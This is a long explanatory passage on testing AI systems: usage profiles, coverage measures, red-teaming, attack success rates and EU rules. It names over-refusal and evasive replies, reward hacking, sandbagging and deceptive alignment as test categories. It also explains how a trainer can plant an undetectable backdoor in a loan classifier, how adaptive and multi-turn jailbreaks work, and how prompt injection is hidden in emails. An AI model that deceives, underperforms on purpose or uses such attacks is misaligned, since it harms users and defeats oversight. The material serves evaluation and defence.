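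GPT-4o's low score on RACE-H is suspicious, because the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82 per cent on the same test. The score may reflect how the researchers ran or marked the test rather than the model's ability to read. Even if the score is wrong, any model with uneven results will look better or worse as the mix changes. But these figures don't measure GPT-4o's reliability in real use, because the researchers chose the mixes for illustration and did not measure them. HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and is independent of the others, so it doesn't apply to long conversations or agents.

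### Whether a general-purpose model has a profile

A sceptic can reply that this approach needs a profile that nobody has. People use the same general-purpose model to check homework, write software and ask about chest pains, and what they ask changes with the news, the season and the model's abilities. A customer who finds a model good at tax questions will send it more of them. Rabanser and colleagues raised a similar objection when they declined to use the classical definition of reliability for agents.

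The difficulty predates language models. Frankl and colleagues conceded in 1998 that a profile of every possible input is far too detailed to obtain for many applications, and that even a crude approximation takes considerable effort. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat estimating profiles as a separate problem, which they don't claim to have solved.

Zhao wants assessors to ask how often a particular group of users will meet a particular kind of failure in a fixed version of a service, rather than how reliable a model is in general. The stationery shop can count disputes in its own records, even though it doesn't know what people everywhere ask language models. If it can't justify exact frequencies, it can work with a range of plausible profiles. If the data support no useful conclusion, Zhao wants the assessor to report that the claim is unsupported.

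In the shop's case, the failure probability is 0.2% + 7.8% × *s*, where *s* is the share of requests that are disputes. If the shop knows only that *s* is between 3 and 10 per cent, the failure probability is between 0.43 and 0.98 per cent. A manager who can tolerate 1 per cent doesn't need a more exact profile, only a check that disputes stay below about 10 per cent. But if *s* could be anything from zero to one, the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 8 per cent, a range too wide to be much use.

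Tunctürk and colleagues derive such ranges from a usage log. If *m* of *M* logged requests are of one kind, they put the expected share of that kind between *m* ÷ (*M* + *s*₀) and (*m* + *s*₀) ÷ (*M* + *s*₀), where *s*₀ is the weight given to prior beliefs. With five disputes in 100 requests and *s*₀ set to 2, the range is 4.9 to 6.9 per cent. This range allows for different prior beliefs but not for sampling error, and a shop whose true share is 10 per cent could also log five disputes in 100 requests.

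In their own experiment, they assumed, without using a log, that 20 per cent of requests would concern chemicals with a single hazard statement. When they let that share vary from 5 to 35 per cent, the range of their estimate of the failure probability widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the models contributed more than uncertainty about use. That won't be true everywhere, but it suggests that a rough profile can be good enough when the kinds of request don't differ too much in difficulty.

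Zhao's answer works well for a narrow service with good records. For a general-purpose model, Zhao largely accepts the sceptic's point by giving up on a single reliability figure. The developer of a popular chatbot can still estimate an average over its users, for example by deployment simulation, which replays the openings of real conversations to a new model. But that average may describe few of the users, just as an average of the two shops would describe neither. Zhao acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the proposed framework as a whole, and that a profile should be judged by whether it helps to predict failures in later use.

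Even with a good profile, the formula is a poor guide to attacks, because someone who discovers a request that makes the bot reveal another customer's address can send it a thousand times, even if nobody has sent it before. Zhao therefore leaves security to adversarial evaluation and worst-case reasoning.

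## What it means to cover a system with tests

A tester who can't try every request can still ask how much of the system the tests have exercised. In conventional software, this usually means measuring code coverage. The function below charges €5 when someone who isn't a library member returns a book more than 14 days late.

```
function late_fee(days_late, is_member):
    fee = 0
    if days_late > 14 and not is_member:
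        fee = 5
    return fee
```

Suppose test A uses a non-member who is 20 days late, test B a non-member who is 3 days late, and test C a member who is 20 days late.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every line | A |
| Branch coverage | Make the whole "if" line come out both true and false | A and B |
| Condition coverage | Make each of its two conditions both true and false | B and C |
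| Modified condition/decision coverage | Show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | A, B and C |

If the program always checks both conditions, tests B and C achieve condition coverage, yet neither runs the line that charges the fee. Modified condition/decision coverage also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Tests A, B and C together meet this requirement because A and B differ only in lateness, A and C differ only in membership, and the outcome changes both times. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough for this measure.

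Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way of showing that airborne software is fit for use. It requires more coverage where a failure would do more harm. Software whose failure could have major effects needs statement coverage. If a failure could be hazardous, the software also needs decision coverage, called branch coverage in the library example. If a failure could be catastrophic, it needs modified condition/decision coverage as well. Engineers must base the tests on the requirements, then measure coverage to find code that the tests missed. Missed code may mean that they forgot a test or a requirement, or that the code serves no purpose.

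Full coverage doesn't show that code is correct. The faulty calculator multiplies with a single statement and no branches, so the test 6 × 7 covers it completely by every measure in the table but doesn't reveal the overflow. If the library's rules charge the fee from the fourteenth day, the library function is wrong, but only a test at exactly 14 days will show it. If children should never pay, the programmer has left out a condition, and coverage can't reveal the omission because it measures only the code that exists. Coverage also doesn't take the oracle into account, so a test that runs the function without checking the fee counts as much as one that checks it.

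Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line of code they never run, so measuring coverage reliably identifies code whose faults the tests would have missed. This helps very little with a learned model.

### One prompt runs nearly all the code

The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. One unit, called a neuron, might compute max(0, 0.8*a* − 0.5*b*), where *a* and *b* come from the previous layer. The program does this calculation whether the prompt is about pruning roses or making nerve gas, and only the values of *a* and *b* differ. A tester who sends the word "hello" can therefore report almost complete statement coverage of the model's code.

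Mixture-of-experts models are partial exceptions. The program sends each token to only a few of the model's many groups of weights, so different prompts use different parts of the model. But the choice of group is learned, and a modest number of varied prompts would probably use every group. Code coverage is still worth measuring in the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that carries out tool requests.

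Testers can't try every input. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings, which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish that nobody would send, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, 10²⁰ would remain, and testing them at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years.

Like a language model, the calculator accepts too many inputs to test them all. Its programmer can test just a few because the code shows which inputs the program treats alike. Someone testing a language model has no such basis for assuming that one request represents another. In the Oxford medical study, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice, so testing either message would have given little indication of how the model would answer the other.

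### Counting active neurons

In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test. They used it in DeepXplore, a tool that looks for inputs on which similar networks disagree.

Suppose a network has four neurons. One test gives them the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, and a second gives 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the two tests together activate the first three neurons, so coverage is 75 per cent. With a threshold of 0.05 it is 100 per cent, and with a threshold of 0.75 it is 50 per cent. The tester has to pick a threshold, and nothing in the specification determines which one is right.

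In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage improved tests of networks that process images. They found that increasing coverage reduced the number of defects detected, made the inputs less natural, and skewed the tests towards particular outputs.

Language models work differently from those networks, so the measure might have suited them better. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried seven coverage criteria on models ranging from BERT, released in 2018, to a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. Under the simplest criterion, at the lowest threshold, ordinary test inputs already activated all of BERT's neurons, so a harder test could not score higher. For Llama 2, coverage on the same kinds of task was 97 per cent at the lowest threshold and 37 per cent at the highest.

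The researchers then asked whether coverage responds to errors or just to anything new. They made small changes to the text of 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly. Some changes did not affect the model's answer, while others made it wrong. For example, one model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the answer.

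The harmless changes raised coverage almost as much as the harmful ones, with an average difference of about 0.3 percentage points. The difference was larger for models of the type used in chatbots. At the highest threshold, error-causing inputs added 4.1 points and harmless ones added 1.9. So coverage carries some information about errors, but a tester who sees it rise usually can't tell whether the new inputs expose errors or are just unfamiliar.

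Coverage did better as a rough check on the variety of test inputs. It rose with a wider spread of inputs in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion and model type, and with a more even mix of categories in 30. Using it to guide a search for error-causing inputs increased the yield by only a few per cent. Adding a test can never lower statement coverage, but coverage under one newer criterion, which measures how neurons vary together, fell when the researchers added error-causing inputs.

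Ren and colleagues studied old and fairly small models, and the models' errors came from deliberate misspellings and word changes, not from ordinary use. They also averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in an input, which may hide a neuron that responds strongly to one word. A better criterion may exist, but the basic difficulty is likely to remain, because a neuron takes part in many behaviours and a failure usually depends on a combination of neurons. If each neuron is counted as on or off, 266 neurons have about 10⁸⁰ possible patterns, as many as there are 20-word strings.

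### Covering situations

Testers can also ignore the system's internals and list the situations it may encounter. Carmakers have a standard for this, ISO 21448, published in 2022, because a car can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. A camera for automatic braking may work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because the intended function isn't good enough for the situation, or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor, fall under a separate standard, ISO 26262.

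ISO 21448 classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. If engineers know that low sun blinds the camera, they can add a radar or switch the function off at sunset, then test the result. They have to search for the hazardous situations that nobody has thought of, for example through long test drives and varied simulations.

This distinction fits many failures of AI systems, in which every component works as intended but the service still fails. For Anthropic, an unsolvable security exercise with an accidental internet connection was an unknown hazardous situation until the summer of 2026.

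Known situations can be laid out in a grid. Suppose a shop's support bot handles six kinds of request in five languages, from four kinds of customer, through three channels. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 combinations. If testing all of them is impractical, as few as 30 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, such as each kind of request in each language. A team that uses a grid will notice which situations it has never tested, such as a refund dispute in Welsh, and this is more useful than knowing which neurons a test activated.

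Each cell of the grid still contains an enormous number of possible conversations, so one success is weak evidence about the rest. The percentage also leaves out any dimension that the team didn't think of. If the grid has no entry for recent bereavement, the bot can pass all 360 tests and still give a grieving customer the wrong fare rule. Car engineers face the same problem, although a car's surroundings obey physical limits that conversations don't. ISO 21448 therefore also calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, which can come from driving in representative conditions. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a sample of real conversations.

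Reusing existing tests can leave most combinations of topic, format and region untested. In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues at Google (2023) imagined a writing tool with users around the world and searched existing sets of adversarial prompts for relevant keywords. The largest set, with nearly 39,000 prompts written by people, had only 1.6 matches with place names per 100 prompts, and 0.6 with formats such as textbook chapters. The researchers then had a language model write prompts by combining lists of harmful topics, formats and regions. This set was less than a tenth of the size but had 41 matches with place names per 100 prompts and about 15 with formats.

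Keyword counts are a crude measure because they miss indirect references. When Radharapu and colleagues read 120 of their own prompts, they found that nearly all referred to a region, often in words the search would not catch. The generated prompts were also uneven, with five places accounting for more than half of the regional matches. The method covers the dimensions its users specify far better than an old test set does, but the researchers concede that it may miss rare or unseen problems.

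### Covering a list of harms

Developers often organise safety tests around a list of harms, such as help with weapons, leaks of private data and encouragement of self-harm. Coverage then usually means the share of listed harms with at least one test. Six prompts are therefore enough for full coverage of a list of six harms, however many ways the system could fail under each one.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a stricter definition in which a category counts only if the search finds a failure in it. With *k* categories, their measure is

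*C* = (number of categories with a detected failure) ÷ *k*

Their six categories are reward hacking, deceptive alignment (pretending to share the developers' aims), leaking data, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), inappropriate tool use and manipulation of the model's written reasoning. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, their automated search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities and reached full coverage, while expert red-teamers with the same number of queries found 12.

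The measure stops a search from collecting 47 versions of one trick, a real risk when a program writes the prompts, but it is less useful for judging the model. If the developer removed every data leak, the best possible score would drop from 100 to 83 per cent, and a flawless model would score zero. A buyer can therefore conclude from a full score that the model has at least six flaws, but not how many it has in total or how often customers will meet them.

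It also gives no information about harms outside the list. None of the six categories obviously includes a wrong refund rule, an answer that changes when a customer rewords the question, or advice that a patient misunderstands. Naming a harm isn't enough if no test checks for it, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

Lists of harms are still useful. Once a harm is on the list and has a good oracle, developers can test for it before every release, much as regression tests check for old bugs. This makes a list a good way to stop familiar failures from recurring, but it covers new ones only if someone anticipates them.

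### A trigger that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can contain a backdoor that even a highly imaginative tester with no list to follow has practically no chance of finding. Such a backdoor lets someone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input.

Their theorem concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It states that if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in the classifier produced by any training procedure so that no efficient black-box test can detect it. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

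Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company trains an honest classifier, then adds a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature matches a message, but only someone with the secret key can produce a matching signature. The company builds the backdoor in three steps:

1. It treats most of each loan application as a message, and some inconspicuous digits as a possible signature.
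2. It adds a check to the classifier that uses the public key to see whether the signature matches.
3. If the signature matches, the classifier reverses its decision. Otherwise it gives the honest answer.

The company can now sell rejected applicants a small change to their paperwork that gets them a loan. The bank's tests won't reveal this, because the honest and altered classifiers disagree only on applications that contain a valid signature. To find one without the secret key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. If each message had exactly one valid signature of 256 bits, a random guess would succeed about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. Seeing some altered applications wouldn't help the bank produce new ones.

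The proof rests on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question was still open when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026).

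Two results from late 2026 weakened related assumptions, but not the assumption that one-way functions exist. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The new algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential, and as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it gives nothing new for other hard problems such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route. One-way functions only have to resist every efficient algorithm, so they can exist even though the hypothesis is false.

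In November, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that serve as a basis for newer encryption. The algorithm doesn't affect the theorem about black-box tests, which needs a one-way function but not one built from lattices. It is more relevant to a second theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, about backdoors hidden even from someone who can read all the weights. That theorem covers a simple kind of network with one hidden layer and assumes that problems on general lattices are hard.

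The new attack exploits the extra structure of particular lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) also describes the general problems as "apparently still standing", though he mentions rumours of further breaks that he could neither confirm nor dismiss. As of early December 2026, no one has proved or broken the assumptions behind either theorem.

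The bank has some defences that don't require finding the trigger. It could insist on proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure, including how it chose its random numbers. It could also add random noise to each application and average the classifier's decisions, which can mask the effect of a small alteration. But a company that knew how much noise to expect could design a backdoor to survive it. Further training may not help, because the researchers show how to build a network that the usual methods leave unchanged.

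The theorem concerns what a malicious trainer can build, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such triggers. The construction contains a signature check that someone added on purpose, and in the simple version an engineer could see the check by reading the classifier's code. The planted trigger also works only for people with the key, whereas anyone may stumble on a small change that causes an honestly trained classifier to make a mistake.

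The planted trigger also adds almost nothing to the probability of failure in ordinary use, because an honest applicant would almost never submit a valid signature by accident. It is a security problem, and a bank that distrusts its supplier can't rule it out with any number of black-box tests. Failures that ordinary customers meet are easier to find in at least one respect, because ordinary requests cause them.

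## What testing with adversarial prompts measures

People find most attacks on AI models by trying one request after another, and developers pay testers or run programs to find them first. The results are usually reported as a percentage, which is easy to misread.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the ideas behind red-teaming to warfare and religion hundreds of years ago. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists then adopted the term. Their red teams work out how an adversary would see a system and where it is vulnerable, whereas penetration testers try to break in.

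In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of what people miss when they have to think of every test themselves.

### How testers look for attacks

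Human testers talk to the model and try to make it misbehave. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 people through online job platforms. These testers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early assistants. Each tester wrote down a plan before starting a conversation. At every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the tester picked the more harmful one. At the end the tester rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers also used the choices between replies to train a second model to score harmfulness, and they used that model to make later assistants safer.

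Human testers are imaginative, but they also take shortcuts. About 50 of the testers wrote roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and some reused one template with different words because they earned more by working faster. The models' training data included computer code, but no tester asked them to write a harmful program.

Perez and colleagues had a language model write the tests instead. Their method has three steps:

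1. One model writes questions.
2. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion weights, answers them.
3. A classifier marks the answers it considers offensive.

The chatbot gave offensive answers to 3.7 per cent of the first half-million questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for provoking offensive answers, and the rate rose above 40 per cent. But the questions became much less varied. Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well, so the training favoured such questions, and 78 per cent now contained the word "invisible".

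Newer automated attacks work in a loop. An attacking model sends a request, a judge model scores how close the reply came to the goal, and the attacker uses the score to revise its next attempt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to jailbreak, or get past the safeguards of, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attempts covered 7,826 harmful goals, and an apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Most of the attacks failed. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

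An attack can also extend over several messages, for example by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. A judge then has to assess the whole conversation. According to Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming, results from single-message tests do not generalise to longer conversations. Anthropic now tests with single requests, longer conversations, outside red teams, automated attackers that adapt, and a live bug bounty, which pays people for the attacks they find.

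### What the attack success rate depends on

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts, in a given test set, that produce the unwanted behaviour. Perez and colleagues found rates of 3.7 per cent and more than 40 per cent for the same chatbot, depending on who had written the questions.

The choice of prompts can change which model looks worst. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in indirect prompt injection, in which people attacked agents by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and other material that the agents read. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, at a rate of 8.5 per cent. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model, 45 per cent succeeded against Gemini, but 51 and 53 per cent succeeded against two other models.

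Some test prompts aren't harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 supposedly forbidden requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. A model may get a bad score for appropriately answering the other nine.

The rate also depends on who or what judges whether an attack succeeded. When three reviewers read 1,000 of Ganguli and colleagues' transcripts, they often disagreed with the testers, and with one another, about which attacks had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Attackers and developers also disagree. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*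 reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model's safeguards soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

A judge that makes different mistakes on different models can create a difference that doesn't exist. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *w* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is

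measured rate = *t* × *a* + *w* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models. On the first, the judge counts 76 per cent of the successful attacks and 16 per cent of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 per cent. On the second, it counts 90 per cent and 30 per cent, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. The second model looks much less safe, even though the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case like this, in which researchers' judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

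### One try or a hundred

The number of tries can matter more than either the prompts or the judge. If a prompt works with probability *p* each time, and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

A prompt that works on average once in 100 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of working at least once in 100 attempts. Over 392 attempts, the probability rises to 98 per cent.

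Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a paper that compared two jailbreak methods on the same model. The new method had a success rate of 89 per cent and the older one 31 per cent. But the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt, so the comparison can't show which method is better. In their own experiment, they sent 160 unaltered requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the sampling randomness set very high. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88 per cent on that model, though a different judge scored the answers.

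An average success rate for single tries, like an agent's average accuracy, doesn't determine how often repeated tries will succeed. A rate of 1 per cent could mean that every harmful request has a 1 per cent chance of working on each try, so that about 63 per cent of requests would work at least once in 100 tries. It could also mean that one request in 100 always works and the others never do, so that trying again makes no difference.

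Real models fall somewhere in between. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance, the probability of at least one success would have exceeded 99 per cent by the 25th attempt. It was actually 78.6 per cent by the 200th, which suggests that some of the test situations were much harder to attack than others. Safeguards reduced the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

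Even a single set of attacks can produce very different success rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition run by Gray Swan AI, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The organisers then ran some of the best attacks against 19 models.

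| What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% |
| Successes per user session, on average | 12.7% |
| Forbidden behaviours produced by one selected attack | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Forbidden behaviours produced within ten selected attacks | Close to 100% for most models |

Any of these figures could appear in a headline. To compare two models, a reader needs to know that both faced the same attacks the same number of times, and that the judge was equally accurate on both.

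### What a successful attack establishes

A successful attack proves that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call much red-teaming an "existence proof" of this kind, which is valuable even without a percentage. The number of attempts it took also gives some idea of how hard the failure is to reach, at least for people with the testers' skill, time and access.

A successful attack doesn't show how often users will meet the failure. In the formula for failure probability, it provides evidence about *f*(*x*), the chance that the model fails on a particular request, but none about *Q*(*x*), how often people send that request. Suppose a tester finds a wording that makes the stationery shop's bot fail half the time. That result doesn't depend on how many customers use the wording, but the shop's failure rate does. The wording adds 5 percentage points to that rate if one customer in ten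 uses it, and practically nothing if one in ten million does.

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know much less, so the researchers treat the competition's rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as the frequency of attacks in the real world. A few skilled participants also had a large influence on the results.

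A lack of successful attacks is weaker evidence than a success. In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in that competition. But for every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with little sign of levelling off. Another week of attacks might have succeeded in some of those 24 scenarios.

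### The case for attacking a model

Testing a system only on ordinary use is a poor way to prepare for attackers. Suppose one conversation in a million comes from a determined attacker. A random sample of 100,000 conversations then has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no attacker. Even if it contains one, the next attacker may do something different, because attackers study a system's defences and look for a way round them.

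A single successful attack can also do serious damage. An agent with access to a company's payment system may reject 999 malicious emails and lose a large sum of money to the next. Defenders therefore need to know whether an attack can work, even if its average success rate is tiny. Attacks that succeed against one model can also work on others. When Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, 44 to 81 per cent worked, depending on the model. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

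One competition is strong evidence that AI agents are commonly vulnerable to prompt injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Even against Opus 4.5, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply to the user. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones do better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection by Gray Swan.

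Adversarial tests can also reveal large differences between models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test from September 2026 in which Scale AI sent six models 1,849 requests written by people. The requests covered eight kinds of cyberattack capability and 20 tactics for persuading a model to help. A judge model counted an answer as a violation if its purpose was to attack a system and it was specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, gave such answers to 44 per cent of the requests. The closed models from leading developers all stayed below 16 per cent, and the best two below 1 per cent.

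Scale AI sells this kind of testing, and its use of a single judge model may have favoured some models over others. But without evidence that the judge was very inaccurate, the difference between 44 and 1 per cent is too large to dismiss as judging error. The test used single messages, so persistent attackers would probably succeed more often against all six models. They could also choose the most permissive model, which limits how much protection careful developers can provide.

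Oathout and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Averaging over all the harmless coding sessions that year would have made the tool look safe without protecting anyone against that group.

### Testing the whole product

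These arguments concern attackers, but red-teaming can cover much more than adversarial prompts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018. The team starts with the harm a product could do and works backwards to the ways it might happen. The same model poses a greater risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps to write stories, so testing the model alone can't show how serious the risk is.

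In one case, an AI service for processing videos relied on an outdated component, and an attacker could gain access to internal systems with a specially made video file rather than an adversarial prompt in the usual sense. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Testing with a library of harmful requests would not have found this fault, because it was in the conventional software around the model.

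Two other cases had no attacker. In one, testers played people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative, and studied a chatbot's replies over several turns. In the other, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and recorded the genders that appeared. Repeating an ordinary request this way measures how often the model behaves badly on it, though the testers still chose the requests.

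Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a well-meaning user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. They also complain that most safety research assumes hostile intent. The criticism that red-teaming ignores ordinary users is therefore unfair to their team. It applies better to a test that sends a fixed list of malicious requests and reports the percentage that succeed.

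A benchmark makes it easy to compare models on harms that people already understand, while a red team can discover new harms and help write the next benchmark. Automation lets a red team try many more attacks and estimate how often a particular one works. But red teams still rely on specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons, and on people to decide whether a reply would upset someone. Even after finding a harmful answer, they often don't know how likely similar prompts are to produce it, or why the model gave it.

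### A loose term

Companies don't always explain which kind of red-teaming they have done. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming covers, who should do it or what developers should report. Some teams were experts who worked for months, while others were members of the public with less than an hour. People with little time tended to reuse the kinds of attack that worked quickly, so harder ones could go untested.

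About two-thirds of the papers (69 of 104) dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong, because a model's answer to a request involving a disputed harm may be acceptable in some contexts.

All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour were published for only half of them. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They don't reject red-teaming, which in every case they examined revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They acknowledge that they could study only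 what companies had made public, and that the companies may do more in private.

### The cost of refusing

A model that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless. Ganguli and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in 2022. The assistant that was hardest to attack generated 16 replies and offered only those that a second model had rated least harmful, and it tended to score well by being evasive.

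Models can also learn to react to a word instead of the request. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which models refused to explain how to buy a can of coke, presumably because "coke" is also slang for cocaine. The problem is harder to solve in cybersecurity, because defenders and criminals need much of the same knowledge. According to Oathout and colleagues, the people who ask AI models for this kind of help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. Someone may want to scan a network for open connections so they can close them. A refusal leaves that person without help, while a criminal turns to another model.

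Suppose a security assistant receives a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious. A stricter filter reduces the success rate of the malicious requests from 10 to 1 per cent, but makes the assistant refuse another 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. The filter prevents 90 harmful answers and blocks 19,980 useful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 90 answers would have done, but the attack success rate shows only a tenfold improvement, because it doesn't count refusals of legitimate requests.

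Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Their graders first score the request without reading the answer, then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Providing a working vulnerability scanner is a moderate problem if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. The testers also write prompts about one topic in four ways to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

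Anthropic also measures both kinds of error, and either result alone would have given a misleading picture of Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's tests, the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread at scale.

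Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, says that providers should evaluate models, particularly before first putting them on the market, and that the testers may be internal or independent. It also calls for monitoring after release.

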